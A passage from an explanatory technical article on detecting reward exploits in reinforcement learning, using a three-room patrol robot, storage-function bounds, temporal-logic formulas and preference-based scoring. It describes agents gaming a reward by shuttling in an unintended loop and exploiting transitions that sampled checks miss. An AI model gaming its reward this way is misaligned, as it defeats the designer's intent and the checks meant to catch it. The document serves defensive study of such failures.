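| C to A | −0.1 | 0.233 − 0.333 = −0.1 |
| C to G | 4.9 | 0.233 + 4.667 = 4.9 |

For a run of 30 steps from A, the limit is 0.7/3 × 30 + 5 = 12.0, exactly what the best plan earns.

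Adding up the inequality around the lap shows that ρ must be at least the lap's cycle mean, so no smaller ρ can work. More generally, the smallest ρ for a finite deterministic graph is the largest cycle mean. If the checker subtracts that mean from every reward, no cycle has a positive sum, so an ordinary storage function exists. Whether a given rate is acceptable depends on the task, and only the designer can decide that.

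The same V and ρ also give an upper bound on the discounted return for any discount factor γ. For an endless run, the bound is ρ/(1 − γ) + V(s₀) minus the lowest value of V. At γ = 0.99, this is 28.3 for the three rooms, and the best policy earns 23.7. As γ approaches 1, almost all of the bound comes from ρ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) treats discounting as a model of how long a process will last. Its example is a process with one step per hour and a 70 per cent chance of running for 20 years, which gives a discount factor of about 0.999998. At that discount factor, ρ would contribute about 115,000 to the bound for the three rooms, and V only 5.

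### Steady states and loops in control engineering

Willems introduced storage functions in control theory in 1972 as a kind of generalised energy. A system is dissipative if its stored energy never rises by more than the energy supplied to it. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (Müller, 2019) surveys the use of storage functions in controllers that repeatedly plan a limited number of steps ahead to minimise a running cost, such as money or energy. If reward is minus cost, the dissipativity condition in the survey is the inequality with ρ.

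An engineer running a chemical plant, for example, may want to know whether to hold it steady or keep changing its operation. If the inequality holds when ρ is the reward per step at the best steady state, no other way of running the plant can earn a higher long-run average. The same is true of a particular loop if the inequality holds when ρ is that loop's average reward. Earlier work on loops used a separate storage function for each step, or treated the whole loop as one large step. Müller reports that, under some technical conditions, the single inequality is equivalent to both approaches.

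The converse is useful for finding exploits. If no storage function works when ρ is the reward at the best steady state, and the system is controllable enough near that state, engineers can construct a loop with a higher average reward than staying there. This holds even if the states are continuous.

Mair and colleagues give an example in which a loop wins. A controller moves a point between positions 1 and 9. Moving from x by u costs

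0.1[(x − 4)² − (u − 4)²] + 6.3.

The penalty for standing still is lowest at position 4, where it is 4.7 per step. But jumping from 1 to 9 incurs a penalty of 5.6, and jumping back gives a reward of 5.6, so the average penalty over the loop is zero.

The storage function V(x) = 0.7x proves that nothing does better. If y is the next position, the inequality with ρ = 0 requires the cost plus 0.7x − 0.7y to be at least zero. Ten times that quantity equals

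(9 − y)(y − 1) + ⅞(9 − x)(9 − y) + 9⁄8(x − 1)(y − 1).

No factor is negative when both positions are between 1 and 9, so the inequality always holds. Mair and colleagues used whole-number positions, but the proof also works for every position in between. The expression is zero only for the jumps from 1 to 9 and from 9 to 1, so the certificate also identifies the best loop.

A certificate can't always single out one loop. For finite systems, Mair and colleagues prove a stricter version of the inequality, with a margin that grows with distance from the best loop. They assume that only one loop has the best average. This assumption fails in the boat race, where full laps and stepping back and forth both earn 0.5 per move. An ordinary storage function can still show that no policy averages more than 0.5.

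Control engineers generally don't regard a loop that gains reward as a fault. Reinhardt and colleagues point out that some systems perform best when they follow a repeating cycle, and that steering them to a steady state can be counterproductive. A patrol designer would say the same about cycling through the three rooms.

### Storage functions for random systems

If transitions are random, the inequality can still apply to every possible outcome, and it then limits the reward of even the luckiest run. This is often too strict. The fair coin that earns 1 or −1 has an average reward of zero, but the smallest ρ that works is 1.

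To limit expected reward, the checker can average over the outcomes:

E[r] ≤ ρ + V(s) − E[V(s′)].

For the coin, the condition now holds with ρ = 0. The dual linear program for end components uses this condition, which requires only an ordinary function of the state.

However, it doesn't show where the system settles. In a deterministic system, the stricter inequality can show that the best controller approaches a particular steady state or loop. In a random system, each disturbance may push the state away again. According to Reinhardt and colleagues, the classic argument works for random systems only in special cases, such as when the disturbances vanish at the steady state or when the system only needs to stay within a set.

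The probability of being in each state can still settle. With the door that sticks half the time, a robot doing laps never settles into a repeating sequence, but the probabilities of finding it in A, B and C approach 25, 25 and 50 per cent. Reinhardt and colleagues therefore state the condition over distributions, using a storage function that assigns a number to the whole distribution. The averaged inequality is a special case in which that number is the average of V.

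Discounting complicates this further. *Functional Stability of Discounted Markov Decision Processes Using Economic MPC Dissipativity Theory* (Bahari Kordabad and Gros, 2022) requires two inequalities, one of which includes the best achievable discounted cost. The two become the same as γ approaches 1. In both, the margin must grow with the difference between the current distribution and the best steady one.

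### Finding a storage function

Checking a proposed V is usually easier than finding one. The standard way to find one is to choose a family of functions, such as polynomials up to a certain degree, and have a computer find the coefficients that give the smallest ρ. Müller warns that this problem generally can't be solved efficiently. Even with a few coefficients, the inequality has to hold at infinitely many combinations of state and action.

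If the rewards and the equations of motion are polynomials, engineers can use sum-of-squares programming to try to write the margin in the inequality as a sum of squared polynomials, which can't be negative. If the state has limits, the formula can include terms built from them, as the proof for positions 1 to 9 did with products such as (9 − y)(y − 1). One such formula proves the inequality for every state at once. For other systems, engineers can replace the equations with polynomial approximations, but the result then holds only approximately. Müller adds that no systematic method exists for nonlinear systems in general.

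A failed search leaves the question undecided. The system may have a loop that earns more than ρ per step, or the chosen family may be too small to contain a suitable V.

The search becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions. Suppose a walking robot has 17 state variables and 6 motors. A general polynomial of degree 6 in these 23 variables has 475,020 coefficients, and the impact of a foot on the ground doesn't follow a polynomial. Merging states is no easier, since dividing each of the 17 state variables into ten ranges gives 10¹⁷ groups. Distributions are harder still, because describing one over 1,000 states already takes 999 numbers, and with continuous states no finite list is enough in general.

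Bahari Kordabad and Gros say that finding a storage function over distributions is very difficult. They propose approximating one with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. A designer could also train a neural network to represent V. Either method would produce a candidate that still needs checking.

A candidate V is still usable if the inequality never fails by more than ε, because adding ε to ρ makes it hold. For example, if every value of V is within 0.01 of a correct one, the inequality can fail by at most 0.02, which raises the limit over 1,000 steps by up to 20. But the designer needs the largest failure over all transitions, and testing a sample gives only the largest failure in that sample. An agent trained to maximise reward may later find a transition that the sample missed, where the reward is high enough to break the adjusted inequality.

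## What the designer must add

Designers with opposite aims can submit the same model and reward, and a check that uses only those will give them the same result. The designer therefore has to add some information about the aim, which can range from one yes-or-no answer to a hundred judgements about recorded runs. Inputs that take less effort to provide leave more errors.

### A second door out of B

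The original building has only one cycle, which is too few to compare these inputs. Suppose a new door leads from B back to A, at the usual step cost of 0.1. The robot can then go from A to B and back, which earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in two steps, or 0.4 per step. The full lap earns 0.7 in three steps, or 0.233 per step. Starting from A with γ = 0.99, shuttling between A and B forever is worth 40.3, lapping forever is worth 23.7, and leaving at once is worth 5.6. A well-trained robot will therefore shuttle and never enter C.

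For the exit designer, both loops are faults. The patrol designer wants the robot to visit all three rooms. Rewarding only B was enough in the old building, because the robot couldn't get back to B without going through C and A, but the new door lets it skip C. The inspection designer, who has the same reward file as the other two, wants the robot to check B as often as possible and doesn't care about the other rooms, so the shuttle is exactly right for that goal.

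The table shows how far each input gets the patrol designer.

| What the patrol designer adds | Full lap | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Warning | Warning |
| "This task has no end" | Pass | Pass |
| A mark on the payment at B | Pass | Pass |
| A permitted rate of 0.233 per step | Pass | Warning |
| "Visit A, B and C again and again" | Pass | Warning that names the missing room |
| Preferences between runs | Pass | Warning, if the designer compares the two loops |

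### Does the task end?

The designer can add as little as one bit of information, stating whether the task is episodic or continuing. The checker then reports every rewarding cycle in an episodic task and none in a continuing task. In the imaginary laboratory with 130 reward functions, a perfect cycle search flagged ten exploits and 30 patrols. If each function were labelled as episodic or continuing, the search would flag only the ten exploits, and its precision would rise from 25 to 100 per cent.

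That calculation assumed that the patrols contained no unwanted loops. If ten of the 30 buildings also had a door that allowed a shuttle, the laboratory would have 20 exploits and the search would report half of them. The bit removes false positives by excluding continuing tasks from the search, so the search also misses every fault in those tasks.

The checker can do a little better if it uses the bit to choose what to look for. Jiang and colleagues argue that average reward is the natural measure for continuing tasks, because an agent that discounts future rewards may sacrifice long-term benefits for short-term gains. For a continuing task, the checker could therefore report the loop with the highest average reward, here the shuttle, and leave the judgement to the designer.

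Some tasks don't fit either answer. For example, if a cooking robot must stir a sauce until it thickens and then serve it, the task is episodic but includes a loop that the designer wants.

### Marking a reward as intentional

A designer can also mark individual rewards as wanted, for example with the `intentional` field in *goodhart*. In audieleon's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for staying alive and a reward of 0.5 times its speed, both marked as intentional. It also receives a small penalty for effort, which is not marked.

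The project's README shows the field in use but doesn't describe its effect on the tool's rules, instead referring users to the command `goodhart --field intentional`. A designer who relies on the mark should also test it by running the tool on two copies of a file that differ only in the mark and comparing the warnings. A file with a known exploit works best because it shows whether the mark would hide a real fault.

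Whatever the field does inside the tool, it applies to a reward, not a behaviour. The lap and the shuttle both collect the reward for entering B from A, so a mark on that reward can't distinguish between them. The same problem arises in audieleon's example, where an agent that stands still for all 1,000 steps collects 1,000 from the bonus for staying alive. The designer presumably wants the agent to stay upright while it moves, but a mark on the bonus also covers standing still.

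Marks are more useful when a checker tests the unmarked rewards. It can treat them as shaping rewards, which should cancel out around every cycle. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a marked reward for collecting rubbish and an unmarked one for approaching a bin. If the robot can gain from the unmarked reward by walking back and forth near the bin, the checker can report that loop even in a continuing task. In the three rooms, the patrol designer would mark every reward, so the checker would have nothing to test.

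The designer must make one judgement per reward. For each such flag in the *Reward Failure Dataset*, audieleon records a justification that a reviewer can dispute. The tool's `--ignore` option takes less thought because it suppresses a whole rule, but this may also hide a useful warning about another reward in the file.

### A permitted rate of reward

The patrol designer can work out what the intended loop earns and give the checker 0.233 as the highest acceptable average. The checker then computes the largest cycle mean, or uses a storage function to prove a bound on the average, and compares the result with 0.233. The old building passes. In the new one, the best cycle earns an average of 0.4, so the checker reports the shuttle.

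The designer of the exit task can set the limit to 0, which gives the ordinary search for rewarding cycles. Declaring a task continuing is equivalent to setting no limit. A rate limit can therefore express everything the yes-or-no answer could.

Calculating the rate by hand is easy for three rooms. For a walking robot, the designer would have to record a good run and measure its average reward per step. If the demonstrator wastes steps, the limit will be too low. For example, a lap with one wasted step earns 0.6 in four steps, or 0.15 per step, and with that limit the checker would report the ordinary lap as a fault. The designer also has to recalculate the limit whenever someone rescales the rewards.

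A loop that stays within the limit can still be the wrong one. In the boat race, a full lap and stepping back and forth have the same average reward, so no limit can separate them. Even when the patrol's back-and-forth loop exceeds the limit, the designer can't tell from that what the loop leaves out.

### Events that must recur

Instead of a number, the designer can list events that must keep happening. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences, with the operators □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". The combination □◇C means that, at every moment of the run, a visit to C still lies ahead, so the robot enters C infinitely often. The patrol designer writes

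□◇A ∧ □◇B ∧ □◇C,

where ∧ means "and". The inspection designer writes □◇B, and the exit designer writes ◇G. None of these formulas contains a reward, so they stay the same when somebody rescales the payments or changes the discount factor.

The checker finds the best cycle and tests whether it includes every event on the list. Here the best cycle is the shuttle, which earns 0.4 per step and includes A and B but not C. The checker can report both the reward and the missing event, so the designer knows what to repair.

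If several cycles tie for the highest mean, the checker must test them all, because the agent may settle into any of them, but it doesn't have to list them. A storage function for the best rate gives an inequality for each arrow, and every best cycle consists only of arrows for which the two sides are equal. The checker keeps those arrows, deletes the states where a required event happens, and looks for a remaining cycle. Any cycle it finds earns the highest rate and avoids the event. In the boat race, if the required events include reaching the far side of the ring, the cycle of stepping back and forth near the start remains after the deletion and fails the test.

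The designer also has to supply a labeling rule that determines which events hold in each state. If the label for C becomes true when the robot touches the doorway, the robot can satisfy the formula without inspecting the room.

"Infinitely often" also sets no deadline. A robot that repeatedly shuttles 100 times and then makes one full lap satisfies the patrol formula and earns an average of 0.3975 per step. At 12 seconds per step, it visits C about once every 41 minutes. The designer can require a visit to C within every six steps, but the robot then does best by alternating a shuttle with a lap, which earns 1.5 in five steps. Repeating the lap alone is the best permitted plan only if the limit is three or four steps.

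### Joining the model to an automaton

Checking a list of events against one cycle is simple, but a formula can also depend on the order of events or on what happened earlier. The usual method for such formulas combines the model with an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states that reads the labels of a run one step at a time.

Three internal states are enough for the patrol formula: waiting for A, waiting for B and waiting for C. When the robot enters the awaited room, the automaton moves to the next state, and after C it returns to waiting for A. The automaton cycles through these states forever if and only if the robot visits every room infinitely often.

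The checker then builds the product, a graph in which each state pairs a room with an internal state of the automaton. Each move in the building becomes a move in the product, and the room the robot enters determines how the automaton's state changes. The robot starts in A, so the first pair is (A, waiting for B).

| Behaviour | Path through the product |
|---|---|
| Full lap | (A, waiting for B), (B, waiting for C), (C, waiting for A), then back to the first pair |
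| Shuttle | (A, waiting for B), (B, waiting for C), (A, waiting for C), then back to the second pair |

After its first trip, the shuttle goes round a cycle on which the automaton never advances. The designer can now check the formula by examining cycles, so the earlier searches can run on the product unchanged. However, the product is a larger graph, with up to 4 × 3 = 12 states here, though the robot can reach only five of them. A list of k recurring events needs k internal states, and more complicated formulas can need far more.

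### Paying for progress

The product also suggests a repair. It contains the move from A to B twice, once from (A, waiting for B), where entering B advances the automaton, and once from (A, waiting for C), where it doesn't. If only the first of these earns the payment of 1, the robot has to visit C between one payment and the next. In code, this takes one flag, which starts each episode as true:

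```python
def reward(room, next_room, ready):
    r = -0.1
    if room == "A" and next_room == "B" and ready["B"]:
        ready["B"] = False
        r += 1
    if next_room == "C":
        ready["B"] = True
    if next_room == "G":
        r += 5
    return r
```

A robot that shuttles now collects one reward and then loses 0.2 on every round trip. Getting from one reward to the next takes at least three moves, so no loop can average more than (1 − 0.3)/3 = 0.233 per move. The lap reaches that rate and satisfies the formula. Rare visits to C no longer help, because each extra round trip loses another 0.2.

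A patrol needs rewards that don't run out, so its flag resets on every lap, unlike the exit designer's one-time flag. The proof that the total reward is limited no longer applies, because it depends on nothing clearing the flags.

The agent has to observe this flag, like any other. Jiang and colleagues mention an established format for such rewards, the reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018. A reward machine represents the reward as an automaton whose structure the agent can see.

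The repair changes which loop is best but doesn't make the robot more likely to loop. At γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is still to leave at once, so the patrol designer should also test the formula against the optimal policy at the discount factor the agent will use.

### Formulas as advice to the learner

A formula can also guide training. Jiang and colleagues turn one into a shaping reward for continuing tasks. They build the product of the model and the automaton, then find every state-action pair from which the agent can guarantee it never breaks the formula. They give these pairs a constant potential, such as 1, and all others a lower one, such as minus the distance to the nearest safe state. The designer doesn't need to know the sizes of the task's own rewards.

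Their automata cover only safety formulas, such as "always stay in the kitchen", which an agent can break at a definite moment. The patrol formula isn't a safety formula, because the robot could always visit C later, so no finite run breaks it. Adding a deadline would make it one, but the potential would then depend on the time since the last visit as well as on the room. Jiang and colleagues restrict themselves to formulas that avoid this dependence on time.

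In one experiment, a sweeping robot got the advice to stay in the kitchen. When only the kitchen needed cleaning, agents with shaping learned much faster than agents without it. When parts of the corridor needed cleaning too, the agents with shaping learned to sweep both, while shielded agents never discovered the reward in the corridor. In a version of cart-pole, the scoring range was given as −2 to 2 instead of −2.4 to 2.4, and even with this small error, shielding earned a lower average reward than shaping.

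A wrong formula does less damage as advice than as a rule. In a check, the formula works like a rule because it alone determines whether the best loop passes.

With shaping, the agent can still recover the best policy for the original reward even if the advice is bad. For the same reason, shaping can't fix the shuttle. When every entry to B is rewarded, the shuttle is the policy the method is meant to recover, whatever the advice about C.

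### Preferences between runs

Some designers can't write down what they want but recognise it when they see it. They can watch pairs of runs and choose the better one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such choices into a score for a reward function, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. For each pair, the checker compares the person's choice with the order of the two returns, and then computes

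σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs on which the person's and the reward's rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The score ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Computing it doesn't require a true reward function for comparison.

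Consider three runs of up to 30 steps from A. The shuttling robot earns 12.0, the lapping robot 7.0, and the robot that leaves at once 5.7. The three designers would rank these runs differently:

| Designer | Ranking, best first | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Leaving, then the two loops tied | −0.82 |
| Patrol | Lap, shuttle, leaving | 0.33 |
| Inspection | Shuttle, lap, leaving | 1 |

Three comparisons are enough to give each designer a different score for the same reward file.

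The coefficient measures agreement over all the pairs, though, so it doesn't show whether the best behaviour is right. After the patrol designer's repair, the lap still earns 7.0 and leaving 5.7, but shuttling earns −2.0. The reward now ranks the lap above the shuttle, as the designer does, but it ranks the shuttle below leaving, which the designer does not. The score is still 0.33, even though the repair changed the best loop from the wrong one to the right one. A checker should therefore list, along with the score, the pairs that the reward and the designer rank differently.

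Muslimani and colleagues consider this sensitivity to the whole ranking an advantage for agents that learn while in use, since people then care about every stage of the agent's behaviour. They also prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged in endless runs if the runs have the same distribution of starting states. Shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, so it could reverse the order of two runs that start in different rooms. It can also reorder recordings cut off after 30 steps, because the potential of the last state doesn't cancel.

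### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The participants chose between reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a small environment for which practitioners had struggled to write good rewards. They picked one that trained a good agent 41 per cent more often when they had the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions. They also reported a mental workload 1.5 times lower with the coefficient, and 82 per cent preferred having it.

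Choosing between finished rewards is easier than writing one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes another 11-person study, in which participants set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation where a craft must touch down between two flags. All the participants saw 15 pairs of clips, the choices a "domain expert" (one of the researchers) had made between them, and the return of every clip under their current weights. Six participants also saw the coefficient.

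Agents trained on the final rewards from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for the group without it. The first group also reported 30 per cent less workload, though it adjusted the weights only slightly fewer times, 44 on average compared with 50.

The groups were very small. For the five people without the coefficient, the average and the standard error were both 20 percentage points, which means that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but one more success in the smaller group would have changed the result considerably.

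The coefficient also needs enough comparisons. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used the coefficient to decide which machine-written rewards to train on in a racing game. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the system kept the five with the highest scores. They compared average rewards rather than totals because a race resembles a continuing task.

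Afterwards they measured how well the score predicted which trained agents a vision-language model would prefer. The score needed about 100 preferences to do clearly better than guessing. Their main experiment collected only ten per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that the filter probably contributed little. A new task might need more than 100, because they drew the smaller sets of preferences from the same 400 comparisons they used for the test.

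At a minute per pair, 100 comparisons take an hour and forty minutes. But in the three rooms, the designer can find the fault by comparing the lap with the shuttle once, and might still miss it after 1,000 comparisons of other runs. The recordings therefore need to include the exploit. For the Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues recorded agents trained on different rewards to get varied behaviour. A cycle search can supply the exploit more directly, because it can construct a run of the best loop even if no trained agent has found it yet.

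### What "minimal" can mean

The same-inputs argument implies that if two designers' intentions require different verdicts on the same model and reward, the designers must supply different inputs. Nothing else is strictly necessary, because a check could then, in principle, look up the right verdict from the inputs.

The minimum the designer must add therefore depends on the question. One bit is enough to settle whether the shuttle is acceptable. The exit and patrol designers both answer no, even though one wants the robot to leave the building and the other wants it to stay, while the inspection designer answers yes. The exit and patrol designers need to give different inputs only for the repair, because the exit designer needs a reward that stops and the patrol designer needs one that resets.

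If designers' intentions can lead to k different combinations of verdicts, the designer must supply at least log₂ k bits. Ten loops, each of which a designer may or may not want, allow 1,024 combinations and so take ten bits. A designer rarely has to supply all ten, because most of these loops will never be optimal. The procedure that requires the least input is to search first, show the designer the best loop, and record whether the designer wants it. If not, the designer repairs the reward and repeats the search.

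A designer's yes or no about one loop applies only to that loop. A designer who approved the patrol lap in the old building hadn't considered the shuttle, which didn't exist yet. The patrol formula rules out the shuttle as soon as somebody adds the door to the model. The formula takes longer to write than a yes or no, but it may save time in a project that changes every week.

A record of the building that the reward was written for also helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating two reward functions as equally likely readings of a designer's intention if they produce similar behaviour in the training environment. In the old building, each run earns the same return whether every entry to B is rewarded or only those after a visit to C, so nothing there could show which rule the designer meant. In the new building, the shuttle earns 0.4 per step under the first rule and −0.1 under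 the second.

If both readings are equally likely, the shuttle averages 0.15 per step, less than the 0.233 that the lap earns under either reading. The shuttle earns more than the lap only if the first reading has a probability above two thirds. A checker with the old model could therefore report that the shuttle beats the lap only under a doubtful reading of the reward. The inspection designer would get the same warning but could dismiss it with one answer.

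### Is this a task specification after all?

A designer who supplies these inputs is no longer solving the original problem, which assumed no task specification. A temporal-logic formula is a task specification, and so is the answer "continuing", because any statement of what the designer wants that isn't in the reward function counts as one. By the same-inputs argument, no cleverer check could avoid this.

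These inputs are still much smaller than a full specification. The patrol formula is used only to choose between two loops. How fast the robot should go, which direction it should travel, and whether it may bump into people are left to the reward.

A designer who can write the formula still needs a reward to train the agent, because no finite run can show whether the robot has satisfied □◇C. The designer could replace the original reward with one generated automatically from the formula, which would reward progress through the automaton. But the formula would then be the only statement of the task. If the designer forgot to include C, the generated reward would favour the shuttle and the check wouldn't detect the mistake. Writing the reward and the formula separately gives the designer a chance to notice a mismatch between them.

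Designers also don't always know in advance what they want. Ma and colleagues point out that written task descriptions are often imperfect because language is vague, and that people refine their expectations by watching agents. The patrol designer may not consider whether C matters until a checker shows a loop that leaves it out.

### Wrong and machine-written inputs

A mistaken formula is easier to notice when it is too strict than when it is too loose. If the patrol designer requires visits to a storeroom that the robot can't reach, no cycle satisfies the formula, and the checker can report this. If the designer forgets C, the shuttle passes without warning. As a safeguard, the checker can display the shortest loop that satisfies the formula. For □◇A ∧ □◇B this is the shuttle, and a designer who sees it will probably notice that C is missing.

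Models can supply preference labels more cheaply than people. In the Gran Turismo study, ten people who knew the game judged pairs of agents, with at least two people judging each pair. They agreed with one another 78.5 per cent of the time. When the vision-language model had both video and driving data, its labels matched theirs 74.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as another person's did. With only video, the figure fell to 63.0 per cent.

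The 2026 study also introduced Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that a program can use to learn a reward from preferences. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit where the smooth version matches the original, random labeling errors don't change which reward is best as long as each pair has less than a 50% chance of being mislabeled. The theorem concerns expected error, so with only a few labels, random errors can still make the wrong reward look best.

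The condition must hold for each pair separately. For example, a model might rank 95 of 100 pairs correctly but always rank the shuttle above the lap because the robot looks busier. That model fails the condition on the pair that matters most. Querying it again repeats the mistake, and high average agreement with people can hide the error.

Ma and colleagues also tested their system with a language model giving the feedback instead of a person. All ten final agents met the limits on collisions and time off the track with human feedback, but only three did with the language model's. The person commented on only one agent per round, which the vision-language model had picked from five. A patrol designer could divide the work the same way, leaving most comparisons to a model but personally judging the lap against the shuttle.
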